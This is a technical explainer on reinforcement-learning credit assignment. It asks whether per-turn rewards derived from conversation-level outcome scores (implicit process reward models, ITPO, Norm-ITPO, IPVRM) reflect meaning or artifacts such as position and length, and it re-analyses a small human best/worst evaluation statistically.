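# Do learned per-turn rewards track meaning or artifacts? The evidence and the tests

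## How a conversation's final score becomes a reward for each turn

A reward model takes a piece of text and returns a number that rates how good it is. Developers use these numbers to train language models by reinforcement learning. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In *Reward Modeling*, Lambert compares the reward model to the environment in older forms of reinforcement learning, such as a game with built-in points. Unlike with a game, developers have to fit a reward model to data, most often people's choices between two answers to the same prompt.

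A turn is one assistant reply, read together with the messages before it. The outcome reward is a single score for the whole conversation, given at its end. A turn reward is the number that a learned model assigns to one turn.

Several recent methods train a reward model only on outcome rewards, with no labels for individual replies, and then use it to assign a reward to each turn. These turn rewards might track what the assistant said, or they might track artifacts such as the turn's position, its length, or chance variation in a single training run.

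### Why there is one score, and why developers want more

People tend to rate a conversation once, after it ends. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, point out that a service can collect such ratings at scale by asking participants how the session felt. They used recorded video conversations that lasted 31 minutes on average. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), a later study of the same recordings, reports an average of 159 turns and lists therapy, education and companionship as settings where raters record only an overall impression. In other tasks there is nothing to score until the end, such as tutoring sessions scored on whether the student finishes with the right answer.

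A single final reward cannot show which turn helped and which hurt, as *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, points out. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. With only a final score, the standard algorithms give the same credit to everything the assistant wrote. In an example from *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), one wrong tool call at turn 3 and the dozens of correct actions after it all receive the same penalty. Zhang's survey counts 56 methods for assigning credit in language-model training, all published between January 2024 and July 2026.

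Evidence suggests that finer-grained rewards help when they are accurate. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer trivia questions in two turns, first searching Wikipedia and then answering. The model's exact-match score on held-out questions was 0 when only the final answer was rewarded. Adding rewards for the search step, but combining all rewards into one total per conversation, raised the score to 0.33. Keeping each reward on the turn that earned it raised the score to 0.50. But the search rewards came from mechanical checks on the tool call and its results. The middle turns of a tutoring session or medical consultation offer no such check, so their rewards have to come from another source.

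### The implicit process reward model

An outcome reward model judges a complete answer, while a process reward model scores each step. Process reward models are usually trained on labels for every step, which human annotators are slow to produce. The usual automatic substitute is to have a language model finish the answer many times from each step and count how often it succeeds. A ten-step solution with eight completions per step therefore needs 80 extra completions. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated that this approach takes about 39 times as much compute as training an outcome reward model. They showed that, with the right definition of reward, a model trained only on whole-answer labels also provides step scores without further training, and they called it an implicit process reward model.

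The definition needs two language models. The reference model, π_ref, stays fixed. The other, π_φ, typically starts from the same parameters and changes during training. Both assign a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) given the text before it. The reward for a token compares the two:

r(token) = β log [ π_φ(token | text before it) / π_ref(token | text before it) ]

Here β is a small scaling constant. If β is 0.05, and π_φ gives a token probability 0.30 while the reference model gives it 0.20, the reward is 0.05 × log 1.5, or about +0.02. If the two probabilities were swapped, the reward would be about −0.02. If they were equal, it would be zero.

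Next, add up the token rewards over everything the assistant wrote in the conversation. The user's messages count as context but contribute no terms of their own. Call the total S. The sigmoid function, σ(S) = 1/(1 + e^(−S)), squeezes this total into the range from 0 to 1, where it can stand beside the outcome reward R, which lies in the same range. Training adjusts π_φ to reduce the cross-entropy loss

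L = −[ R log σ(S) + (1 − R) log(1 − σ(S)) ]

averaged over many conversations. For a single conversation the loss is smallest when σ(S) equals R. If R is 0.8, that happens at S ≈ 1.39. If R is 1, a larger total always lowers the loss, and if R is 0, a smaller one does. In practice, then, π_φ comes to give higher probability than the reference model to the text of successful conversations, and lower probability to the text of failed ones. The loss has no term for any single turn, and how the total divides among the turns depends on the network and the data.

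Why should the pieces of such a total mean anything? Yuan and colleagues offer a theorem. Take the running sum of token rewards up to some point in the text. It equals

β log E[ exp(S/β) ]

where the average E runs over all the ways the reference model might complete the text from that point. The running sum is therefore a kind of forecast of the final total, and the reward for a step is the amount by which the step moves the forecast. The forecast is of the model's own total S and not of the true outcome, so its value for judging real conversations depends on how well S fits.

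Yuan and colleagues tested the idea on math problems, where the implicit model was better at picking out correct solutions than a model trained on automatically labelled steps. Others have used it during live training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME, a method that updates the implicit reward model on each new batch of answers and gives every token its own reward. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to whole steps of an agent's run, such as one action on a shopping website. They fit the log-ratio to pairs of better and worse runs, using the previous snapshot of the agent as the reference model.

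### ITPO and its normalised version

In *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the implicit reward model to conversations between an assistant and a user. The turn rewards from their method, ITPO, prompted the question about meaning and artifacts. They avoided human step labels because these do not scale (one math project needed 800,000 of them), and judge models because they are slow and often biased.

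Each of the three tasks has its own outcome score. In math tutoring, the user has a complete problem but reveals it a piece at a time, and the outcome reward is 1 if the assistant's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In document writing, the assistant drafts and revises an article toward a target text it cannot see, and the outcome is a BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences the draft shares with the target. In medical recommendation, the assistant questions a patient and then gives a diagnosis and advice. A wrong diagnosis scores 0 out of 10, a right one with vague or bloated advice scores 1 or 2, and a right one with advice that matches the reference scores 8 to 10. The data sets are small, with 500 math problems, 500 articles and 550 medical cases. Conversations last at most five turns in the first two tasks and six in the medical one.

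In the training conversations, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a language model with 14 billion parameters, plays the user in place of a human. Its instructions are to be vague at the start and let the assistant ask for details. The same model acts as the judge when an outcome needs one. The assistant being trained, called the "policy", has 3 billion parameters in most experiments and 4 or 7 billion in additional runs on document writing. The implicit reward model starts from the same parameters as the policy.

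In each training iteration, the policy generates eight conversations for each starting prompt, and each conversation receives an outcome reward. The implicit reward model is updated on those outcomes, then supplies the turn rewards used to update the policy. Wang and colleagues also subtract a small penalty per token from the policy's score to discourage rambling, but they fit the reward model to the task outcome alone.

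ITPO's turn reward is easy to state once the token rewards are in hand. For turn k, add up the rewards of the tokens in that turn:

S_k = sum of r(token) over the tokens of turn k

The turn rewards of a conversation add up to its total S. Each is the sum of the turn's token rewards, not their average, so a longer reply has more terms. Wang and colleagues prefer turn rewards because the token rewards were erratic. In a tutoring conversation they show, the rewards of ordinary words such as "with" and "please" fluctuated between training steps, while the first reply had the highest turn sum from step 20 onward. They interpret that high sum as credit for clearing up an ambiguity early, but this is one conversation that they chose.

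The raw sums have a drawback for training, which is that their scale drifts. Wang and colleagues found that the slope relating S to the real outcome kept changing as training went on, even on a fixed set of conversations. Their remedy, Norm-ITPO, keeps only the relative sizes of the turn sums and takes the scale from the outcome itself. It first turns the sums into weights with a softmax,

w_k = exp(S_k/η) / [ exp(S_1/η) + … + exp(S_K/η) ]

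where K is the number of turns and η is a temperature, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.4 in all three tasks. The reward for turn k is then w_k × R.

Take a conversation of four turns with an outcome reward of 0.8.

| Turn | Turn sum S_k (ITPO) | Weight w_k at η = 0.4 | Reward w_k × 0.8 (Norm-ITPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
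| 4 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The second turn gets more than half of the credit. The third has a negative sum, but its normalised reward is positive because softmax weights are always positive. Apart from rounding, the last column adds up to the outcome. The turn sums also add up to 0.8, but only by coincidence. The loss compares the outcome with σ(0.8), which is about 0.69, so a further training step on this conversation would push the total up. If the outcome had been 0, every normalised reward would be 0, whatever the weights.

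The temperature η controls how concentrated the credit is. At η = 0.1, the second turn would get about 97% of it, and at η = 4, each of the four turns would get between 23% and 28%. The softmax doesn't change the ranking of the turns at any temperature.

Wang and colleagues also interpret the weights in Bayesian terms. If exactly one turn decided the outcome, every turn was equally likely beforehand to be that turn, and the turn sums are evidence about which one it was, then w_k is the probability that turn k was decisive. This interpretation depends on those assumptions and is not a test of them.

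The two versions also update the policy differently. For training to converge, ITPO needed a second signal, computed from the plain outcome reward and mixed in at equal weight. Norm-ITPO used only its turn rewards, which already contain the outcome as a factor.

### Other ways to get turn rewards

The most direct alternative is to prompt a capable language model, called a judge model, to divide the credit. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-4o read a finished social dialogue and rate each utterance's contribution from 0 to 1, then multiplies that rating by the whole episode's score. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* uses a similar prompt that instructs the model to make the turn values sum to the session score.

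A value model predicts the final score from the conversation so far, and each turn earns credit according to how much it raises or lowers the prediction. *Turn-PPO* (2026) makes these estimates turn by turn instead of token by token. Direct regression is the method most similar to ITPO, since it also splits one score into many, but it uses no reference model or log-ratio. Lee and colleagues train a network to output a number for each turn, minimising the squared error between the sum of these numbers and the session score. They also use the listener's facial expressions to guide the split.

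### The best/worst test

To test whether ITPO's turn rewards make sense to people, Wang and colleagues had three human experts mark the best and worst turns in each of 32 conversations, based on response quality. The turns with the highest and lowest rewards matched about 75% of those labels, compared with 25% for random picks. They concluded that the reward model "captures meaningful semantic preferences rather than relying on stochastic artifacts".

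## What the theory says outcome scores can reveal about single turns

Wang and colleagues framed their result as reflecting either semantic preferences or stochastic artifacts, but agreement with human labels has at least one other possible explanation.

### Noise, stable cues and meaning

Noise is variation in the turn rewards that comes from sampling or initialisation and would not recur in a new training run. If the rewards were only noise, best/worst agreement would be near 25%, the rate for random picks. A result of 75% is therefore strong evidence that the rewards are not only noise.

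A non-semantic cue is a stable feature of a turn, such as its position, length or formatting, that can predict labels without using the turn's content. Suppose that most tutoring conversations end in a long worked solution, that experts often mark this last turn as the best, and that the reward model gives long replies high rewards. Agreement between the model and the experts would be high after every retraining, so it would not be stochastic, but the model would have learned very little about tutoring.

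A semantic preference means that the turn reward depends on what the turn says in its context. The reward stays the same when the turn is reworded and changes when its content changes.

Evidence against noise supports a stable cue as much as it supports meaning, but contrasting "semantic" only with "stochastic" leaves out the stable cue. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to change something and observe how the rewards change. The table lists what each explanation predicts for three such changes. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run.

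| Explanation | New training run with another seed | Rewording with the same meaning | New content with the same position, length and format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Ranking of turns changes | Rewards may move, in no consistent direction | Rewards may move, in no consistent direction |
| Non-semantic cue | Ranking recurs | No change, unless the rewording alters the cue | No change |
| Semantic preference | Ranking recurs | No change | Rewards follow the content |

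Changing the seed can distinguish noise from a cue or a preference, but it cannot distinguish a cue from a preference. Rewording can do that only if it changes the cue, for instance by doubling a reply's length without adding content. Real turn rewards may also combine all three, such as a semantic preference, a bonus for length and some noise.

### Quality and contribution

Even a reward model that responds to meaning could be responding to either a turn's quality or its contribution. Quality is how good the turn is as a reply. Contribution is how much the turn changed the expected outcome, which is the average outcome reward expected after the turn minus the average expected before it.

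Suppose a student asks how to find an area but doesn't name the shape. The assistant replies, "What shape is it, and which lengths do you know?" The student answers, and the assistant writes a clear, complete solution. If the chance of a correct final answer was 20% at the start, 80% after the question and 90% after the solution, the question raised it by 60 percentage points and the solution by 10. An expert asked to pick the better response might still choose the solution, because it is thorough and the question is one plain line.

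The three experts in Wang and colleagues' test picked the best and worst turns by response quality. In Yuan and colleagues' theorem, the reward for a stretch of text is a change in a forecast, which is much closer to the text's contribution to the outcome, the quantity developers want for credit assignment. A reward model that had learned contributions perfectly would lose points on the best/worst test wherever quality and contribution differed, while a model that had learned only to recognise polished replies could do well.

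A reply's quality often matches its effect on the chance of success. For example, a reply with a wrong formula is poor and also makes success less likely. But ITPO's simulated users are vague, so plain questions that make success possible should be common.

### Why a total does not fix its parts

The training loss compares the outcome with the total of the turn rewards. Here are two ways to divide the same total over four turns:

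| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Second split | 0.2 | 0.75 | −0.1 | 0.15 | 1.0 |

Turn 3 is the best and turn 2 the worst in the first split, and the second split reverses them. Both splits total 1.0, which gives σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73, so the loss on this conversation is the same for either split, whatever the outcome was. If an expert had labelled turn 3 best and turn 2 worst, the first split would match both labels and the second would match neither. The softmax in Norm-ITPO cannot correct this because it takes these turn sums as its input. At a temperature of 0.4, turn 2 would receive 13% of the credit under the first split and 63% under the second.

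The swap is an instance of a general construction called potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state of the conversation (the text so far). Then define new turn rewards

r′_k = r_k + Φ(state after turn k) − Φ(state before turn k)

When these are added up over the conversation, every intermediate value of Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is

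sum of r′ = sum of r + Φ(end) − Φ(start)

If Φ is zero at the start and the end, the total does not change. For the table above, Φ is 0.7 after turn 2 and zero everywhere else, which adds 0.7 to turn 2 and takes 0.7 from turn 3. Conversely, for any two splits with the same total, the running sum of their per-turn differences is a potential that converts one into the other. In a conversation with K turns, K − 1 numbers can therefore be chosen freely.

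Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that rewards related in this way have the same optimal policy, and *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) builds on that result. Either split therefore works if the only goal is the best possible assistant and training can reach the optimum. The choice matters when the goal is to find out which turn was best, because the two splits give opposite answers.

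### What normalised probabilities add

There is a good reply to this argument. The splits above are arbitrary numbers, but the rewards in an implicit process reward model are log-ratios of probabilities, and probabilities have to add up to 1. For any given history, average exp(r/β) over all the replies that the reference model might give. The reference probabilities cancel, the trained model's probabilities remain, and they sum to 1:

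E[ exp(r/β) ] = 1

A model therefore cannot add 0.7 to the reward of every possible reply at turn 2. If some replies go up, others have to come down. Rafailov and colleagues use this to show that the log-ratio form selects one particular reward from each family of rewards that differ only by shaping. They work with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers with the same log-ratio as its reward. At the optimum,

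β log(π/π_ref) = r + V(next state) − V(current state)

where r is the underlying reward and V is the value of a state, a forecast of the rewards still to come. The selected reward is the underlying one plus a change in forecast. This bears on quality and contribution too. If r were the intrinsic quality of each reply, the log-ratio would still not return r. It would return a shaped version, with the effect on later turns included.

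A toy case shows how the split is determined. Suppose a conversation has two assistant turns. The assistant either asks a question or guesses in the first turn, then gives a short or long answer in the second. The reference model gives each option a probability of one half, and β is 1.

| Conversation | Probability under the trained model | Probability under the reference model | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
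| Ask, then short | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Ask, then long | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Guess, then short | 0.18 | 0.25 | −0.33 |
| Guess, then long | 0.02 | 0.25 | −2.53 |

When the probabilities are hidden and only the totals are known, Yuan and colleagues' theorem gives the reward for asking as the log of the average of exp(S) over the two conversations that begin with asking. The average is 1.6 and its log is 0.47. The only possible split therefore assigns the whole 0.47 to asking and zero to either answer after it.

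Suppose we move 0.3 of the reward from the first turn to the second in "ask, then short". The rewards become 0.17 and 0.30, with the same total. But the short answer now has a probability of 0.675 after the question, which leaves 0.325 for the long one, so the total for "ask, then long" drops from 0.47 to −0.26. We could detect the change if we knew all four totals, but not if we knew only those for "ask, then short" and "guess, then short", because both splits fit those two exactly.

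Knowing every total thus removes the freedom that shaping describes, at least when the assistant writes all the text. But it does not make the turn rewards equal to contributions as defined above, because the theorem's forecast is not an ordinary average. Yuan and colleagues prove that this forecast lies between the average total over the reference model's completions and the highest total among them, and that it approaches the highest as β shrinks. They consider this a strength because a weak model's sampled completions often miss solutions that exist, which makes a plain average rate good steps too low.

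The effect is large at β = 0.05, the value they use. If every completion totals either 1 or 0 and half of them total 1, the plain average is 0.5 but the forecast is 0.97. If only 1% total 1, the forecast is still 0.77. A turn that raises that share from 1% to 50% therefore earns about 0.20, while a turn that raises it from 50% to 100% earns about 0.03, although both raise the average by nearly the same amount.

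### Finite samples

Nobody knows the total for every possible conversation, and ITPO samples only eight per prompt. Replies longer than a few words almost always differ in wording, so after the first assistant turn, each of the eight conversations has its own history. The data then contain only one continuation of each history, with no alternative for comparison. Probabilities must still sum to 1, but the model can raise the probability of the observed reply without fitting the data any worse, by lowering the probabilities of replies that nobody sampled. This is the same situation as the toy case with two recorded conversations instead of four.

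In practice, the split depends on how the network generalises. Because all conversations share the same parameters, the network can learn from patterns across conversations that a single total can't reveal. Suppose clarifying questions appear at turn 1 in some conversations and at turn 3 in others, and conversations that contain one succeed more often. A simple way to fit all the totals is to reward clarifying questions wherever they occur. Ordinary regression similarly recovers the separate effects of several ingredients from total scores, as long as the ingredients vary independently. If successful conversations also tend to have longer replies or a certain closing phrase, rewarding length or the phrase fits the totals as well, so outcome data can teach a model to reward such cues as well as meaning.

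Rafailov and colleagues give an encouraging example. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on preferences between whole summaries of Reddit posts. They then introduced two errors into a correct summary of a post about a salary negotiation, changing the offer from 38 thousand to 250 thousand and the entry-level job to a management position. The token rewards singled out both errors, while the rewards for the other words barely changed. Rafailov and colleagues present this as a qualitative sign that calls for larger studies. The example also comes from a task with a single reply and no intervening user messages.

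Lee and colleagues' work on recorded video conversations shows that reward models can predict session scores about equally well and still reward single turns differently. Two of their models had squared errors of 172.2 and 176.9, compared with 245.5 for always guessing the average score. To compare the models' rewards for single turns, Lee and colleagues took the mean reward of turns after which the listener looked pleased and subtracted the mean for all other turns. The difference was 0.007 for the first model and 0.063 for the second. It was 0.087 for people who judged the same kind of text without seeing any faces.

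The second model's larger difference is unsurprising because it was also trained on the listeners' expressions. More tellingly, the session error hardly reflected this difference and was even lower for the model whose turn rewards were nearly flat. Lee and colleagues trained each model once, by direct regression without a log-ratio, so the normalisation argument does not apply to these models.

### Random replies from users

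Conversation adds a difficulty that single answers do not have, because somebody else writes half of the text. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, work out what happens to the log-ratio when an assistant's turns alternate with messages from outside. For the best possible policy, given a penalty for straying from the reference model, the outcome splits into three terms:

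outcome = sum of the assistant's log-ratio rewards + starting value + luck

The starting value depends only on the prompt. The luck term is a sum over all the outside messages. Each message adds the value of the conversation after it arrived, minus the average value over the messages that could have arrived at that point.

In Xiong and colleagues' own application, the outside messages come from a code interpreter. The same program returns the same output, so luck is zero and the rewards account for the outcome exactly, apart from the starting value. They warn that this does not hold for chat with a human or another language model. In those settings, the loss is biased, and training on it does not lead to the best policy.

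If a tutor asks, "Can you tell me more?", one student might supply the missing radius, raising the chance of success to 80%. Another might answer, "It's just a circle," lowering it to 30%. If both answers are equally likely, the expected chance after the question is 55%, and luck adds or subtracts 25 points even though the assistant's words are the same. User messages contribute no terms to the total S, so the running sum doesn't change when the student's answer changes the chance of success. Training still pushes S towards the outcome, and the model can do that only by raising or lowering the rewards of the assistant's turns. The tutor's next reply may therefore get credit for the student's helpfulness.

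This closely describes ITPO's setting. Wang and colleagues note that users with the same goal may phrase things very differently, and they name this variance as one of the two main obstacles to training. They also instruct the simulated user to make occasional mistakes, such as misspellings, wrong dates or false information.

The starting value also causes a problem for ITPO, because its cross-entropy loss scores each conversation separately. In DPO, the starting value cancels because the method compares two conversations from the same prompt. On an easy problem where almost every conversation succeeds, minimising ITPO's loss requires a high total for almost every conversation, which normalised probabilities cannot provide. The model can still raise the probabilities of the conversations in its sample by lowering those of others, which is again the finite-sample problem.

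Xiong and colleagues suggest training a separate value model, estimating the luck term by sampling, and correcting the loss for it, but they leave this to future work.

### Training on partial answers instead of totals

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar diagnosis from the practical side in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. They call the credits that the standard loss produces "weakly identified" because the loss constrains only their total, and they warn that the scores may reflect formatting or other features that happen to accompany success. They also cite earlier findings that log-ratio rewards rely on surface tokens.

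Their alternative, the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), keeps the log-ratio and changes what it has to predict. For a prefix, meaning the first t tokens of an answer, they take the running sum of rewards and divide by the number of tokens:

v(t) = (1/t) × [ r(token 1) + … + r(token t) ]

The training loss then pushes v(t) at every prefix above a margin m if the final answer was right and below −m if it was wrong. A step's score comes from the change in v(t) across that step.

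Every prefix of a successful answer therefore receives a positive label, even if it contains a mistake that the rest of the answer repairs. Gao and colleagues accept this noise because the target is the chance of eventual success from each prefix, and a single sampled outcome is an unbiased but noisy estimate of that chance. Moving credit from step 3 to step 2 now affects the loss, because it changes the value of every prefix that ends between them.

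They tested the models on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model has to find the faulty reasoning step in a written solution to a math problem. The problems come from four collections that range from school arithmetic to olympiad questions. In this line of work, a solution's label is usually the position of its first wrong step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that it can be unclear what "correct" means for steps that build on an error. ProcessBench results are F1 scores, given here out of 100. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of two rates, so it is low if either rate is low.

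Gao and colleagues also ran a whole-answer test called best-of-N. The reward model picks one answer out of 4, 16 or 64, and the score is the percentage of picks that are correct. The table gives averages for four starting models.

| Starting model | Best-of-N: implicit process reward model | Best-of-N: DPO reward model | Best-of-N: IPVRM | ProcessBench: implicit process reward model | ProcessBench: DPO reward model | ProcessBench: IPVRM |
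|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.1 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.4 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 27.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 19.9 | 20.7 | 30.0 | 31.9 | 38.3 |

On Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, the new target raised the ProcessBench average by almost 14 points over the implicit process reward model and by 11 over the DPO version. The Llama results are more useful for comparing how well models score whole answers and single steps, because the implicit process reward model and IPVRM differ there by less than half a point at picking whole answers but by 6 to 8 points at finding the faulty step.

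In a further experiment, Gao and colleagues trained variants of IPVRM on the same outcome labels but put more weight on either early or late prefixes. On Qwen3-0.6B, the late-weighted variant was better than the early-weighted one at picking whole answers to one set of math problems (46.5 against 43.1) but worse at locating errors on ProcessBench (37.2 against 40.1). The same pattern held on Llama-3.2-1B. A developer who chose between these variants by how well they rank finished answers would therefore choose the one that is worse at locating errors.

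Weak identification explains only part of the gains. The training answers marked steps with tags such as ASSESS and VERIFY, while ProcessBench solutions use another format, so the older models may have done poorly partly because the layout was unfamiliar. Gao and colleagues also give this as a partial explanation. They changed several things at once, including the division by length, the margin and β, which was 10 instead of 0.05. Removing the margin lowered the ProcessBench average on Qwen3-0.6B from 39.1 to 37.0, so the margin explains only a small part of the rise. The scoring rule matters more. When they scored each step by the running sum up to its end, as Yuan and colleagues had done, instead of by the step's own tokens, IPVRM fell to 32.1 and the implicit process reward model to 23.8, though IPVRM still scored higher.

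A better signal can still be inaccurate. Gao and colleagues compared the value change at a single token with the success of one fresh completion from that point, and found a correlation of only 0.02. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because one token rarely decides a long solution and one completion is a noisy measure. They regard the single-token signal as useful for guiding training, not as an estimate of the eventual result. All of their tests use math problems with checkable answers, where no user replies partway through.

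### How well ITPO's totals track outcomes

Wang and colleagues checked their reward model against real outcomes at the level of whole conversations. During training, they ranked each group of conversations that started from the same prompt twice, once by the summed reward S and once by the outcome reward. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It quickly settled between 0.5 and 0.75. Eight conversations form 28 pairs, so leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.5 means the rankings agree on 21 pairs and disagree on 7. At 0.75, they disagree on about one pair in eight.

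This is useful evidence because totals made of pure noise would have a τ near zero, and comparing conversations from the same prompt prevents the model from scoring well just by recognising easy problems. Reading turn rewards as forecasts also depends on how well S fits the outcome, and here the fit is decent but incomplete.

The calculation doesn't depend on how reward is split between turns. Moving 0.7 from the third turn to the second in every conversation would leave every S, and therefore τ, unchanged. A high τ also doesn't show that a model rewards meaning rather than a stable cue, because a model that rewarded only a format common in successful conversations could also rank them well. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, PRIME's token rewards were erratic, but its totals gave the same range of τ as ITPO's.

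## What the human best/worst comparison found

The best/worst test uses single turns instead of totals. Wang and colleagues report drawing 32 conversations at random from a fixed set of 400, made by running 50 validation prompts eight times each. The three experts independently picked the best and worst turn in each conversation, then settled their disagreements through adjudication, which left 64 agreed labels.

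| Who or what made the picks | Matches out of 64 | Share | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random picks (expected) | 16 | 25% | 0 |
| ITPO | 47 | 73.4% | 0.65 |
| Norm-ITPO | 48 | 75% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 58 | 90.6% | 0.88 |

The last column is (share − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. Wang and colleagues ran Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google language model, with extended reasoning as a reference for what the strongest models could do. It was not trained on the outcome scores.

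ITPO and Norm-ITPO differ by only one label. The softmax in Norm-ITPO cannot reorder turns, so this difference must arise because the two reward models were trained separately. It is not evidence of whether normalising helps.

Wang and colleagues don't report separate counts for best and worst turns. A score of 48 could mean that the model correctly identified 24 of each, or that it identified all 32 worst turns but only 16 of the 32 best.

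### How far 48 is from guessing

If a guesser picks one turn of a four-turn conversation at random as the best and a different one as the worst, there are 4 × 3 = 12 equally likely pairs of picks. One pair matches both labels. Two match only the best label, because the pick for worst must then be one of the two unlabeled turns. Another two match only the worst label, and the remaining seven match neither.

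The table compares this guesser with one who is allowed to name the same turn as both best and worst.

| Matches in one conversation | Picks must differ | Picks may coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels | 1/12 | 1/16 |
| Exactly one | 1/3 | 3/8 |
| Neither | 7/12 | 9/16 |
| Expected total over 32 conversations | 16 | 16 |
| Standard deviation of that total | 3.65 | 3.46 |

Wang and colleagues describe 16 as the expected agreement when the best and worst turns must be distinct, but the expectation is the same without that requirement. Each label has a one-in-four chance of a match either way, and expected values add up even when the events are linked. The requirement does widen the spread, because a guesser who gets the best turn right has also ruled out one wrong option for the worst turn, so correct guesses come in pairs slightly more often.

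Norm-ITPO's 48 matches are 32 more than expected from guessing, a difference of almost nine standard deviations. If the conversations are independent, the probability of guessing 48 or more correctly is below 1 in 30 trillion. The baseline is correct for four-turn conversations. The chance rate would be 20% with five turns and 33% with three, but no plausible mix of lengths would bring guessing near 75%.

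So this comparison rules out only that the reward model was guessing uniformly. A stable cue such as position could still explain the agreement. In three of the four labelled conversations that Wang and colleagues print, the experts marked the opening reply as the worst. Even so, the abstract of the version at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, describes the learned preferences as "semantically aligned with human judgment".

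### How precise the 75% is

If the 64 labels were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the match rate (48 of 64) would run from about 63% to 84%. But each conversation supplies two labels, and the reward model can miss both if the conversation is hard for it. Even under random guessing, the two matches in a conversation have a correlation of 1/9, which raises the standard deviation from 3.46 to the 3.65 shown in the table above. The correlation could be much larger for a trained model.

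Conversations that begin with the same prompt may also resemble each other. All four of the printed conversations begin with the same prompt, and Wang and colleagues present two as low-performing and two as high-performing, which would be somewhat surprising in a random draw. If they had drawn 32 conversations at random from 400, each prompt would have supplied 0.64 conversations on average, and the probability that at least one prompt supplied four or more is only about 9%. They may instead have drawn eight prompts at random and taken two good and two bad conversations from each, which also makes 32. In that case the 75% describes relatively extreme conversations, and the paper doesn't show whether those are easier or harder to label than ordinary ones.

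"High-performing" is relative here. One such conversation had an outcome score of 0.19, and the two low-performing ones had 0.09 and 0.11. All three scored below the untrained policy's average of about 0.25 on document writing in Wang and colleagues' main evaluation, so the experts were choosing the best turn from conversations that had mostly gone badly.

A standard formula shows how much clustering could matter. If the labels come in groups of m, and any two labels in a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

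1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing 64 by this factor gives the number of independent labels that would carry the same information. Wang and colleagues report no correlations, so every value of ρ below is an assumption. The grouping into eight prompts is also an assumption, made by extending the pattern of the printed examples to the whole sample.

| Assumption | Equivalent independent labels | 95% interval for 75% |
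|---|---|---|
| All labels independent | 64 | 63% to 84% |
| Both labels in a conversation always match or miss together | 32 | 58% to 87% |
| Eight prompts with eight labels each, ρ = 0.1 | 38 | 59% to 86% |
| Eight prompts with eight labels each, ρ = 0.3 | 21 | 53% to 89% |
| Eight prompts with eight labels each, ρ = 1 | 8 | 41% to 93% |

Even in the last row, which assumes that a prompt's eight labels are either all right or all wrong, the lower limit stays above 25%, so guessing doesn't explain the result even after allowing for clustering. Clustering does make the 75% estimate less precise, and the true rate could be not much better than half or close to Gemini's.

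*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers a related problem and gives some idea of which rows are realistic. Shen and colleagues asked four judge models to mark the first mistake in each run where a coding agent had failed to fix a software bug, then checked the marks by restarting the agent from points along the way. For 132 of 162 labels (81%), the marked step either came after the decisive loss or was one where the agent's chance of success did not fall. The ordinary interval was 75% to 87%, but resampling whole tasks instead of single labels gave 70% to 92%, almost twice as wide. With roughly eight labels per task, that widening corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Their labels probably overlap more than the ITPO ones, since several judges marked the same run and two of them gave nearly identical answers, so ρ = 0.3 is more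 a pessimistic case than a typical one.

Researchers can avoid the problem by labelling examples from many different participants or prompts. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), which classifies what people say to an AI assistant around the games Connect Four and Othello, added 150 turns to its human validation sample, with at most one from each participant. Wang and colleagues could have used 32 conversations from 32 different prompts without any extra labelling.

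The gap between Gemini, which missed 6 labels, and Norm-ITPO, which missed 16, is also uncertain. If Norm-ITPO missed every label that Gemini missed, a sign test on the labels where they differ gives a p-value of about 0.002. If their misses did not overlap, it is about 0.05. Both figures treat the labels as independent, so they overstate the evidence. Still, Gemini, a general model that simply read the conversations, probably reproduced the experts' choices better than the reward model did.

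### What the experts were judging

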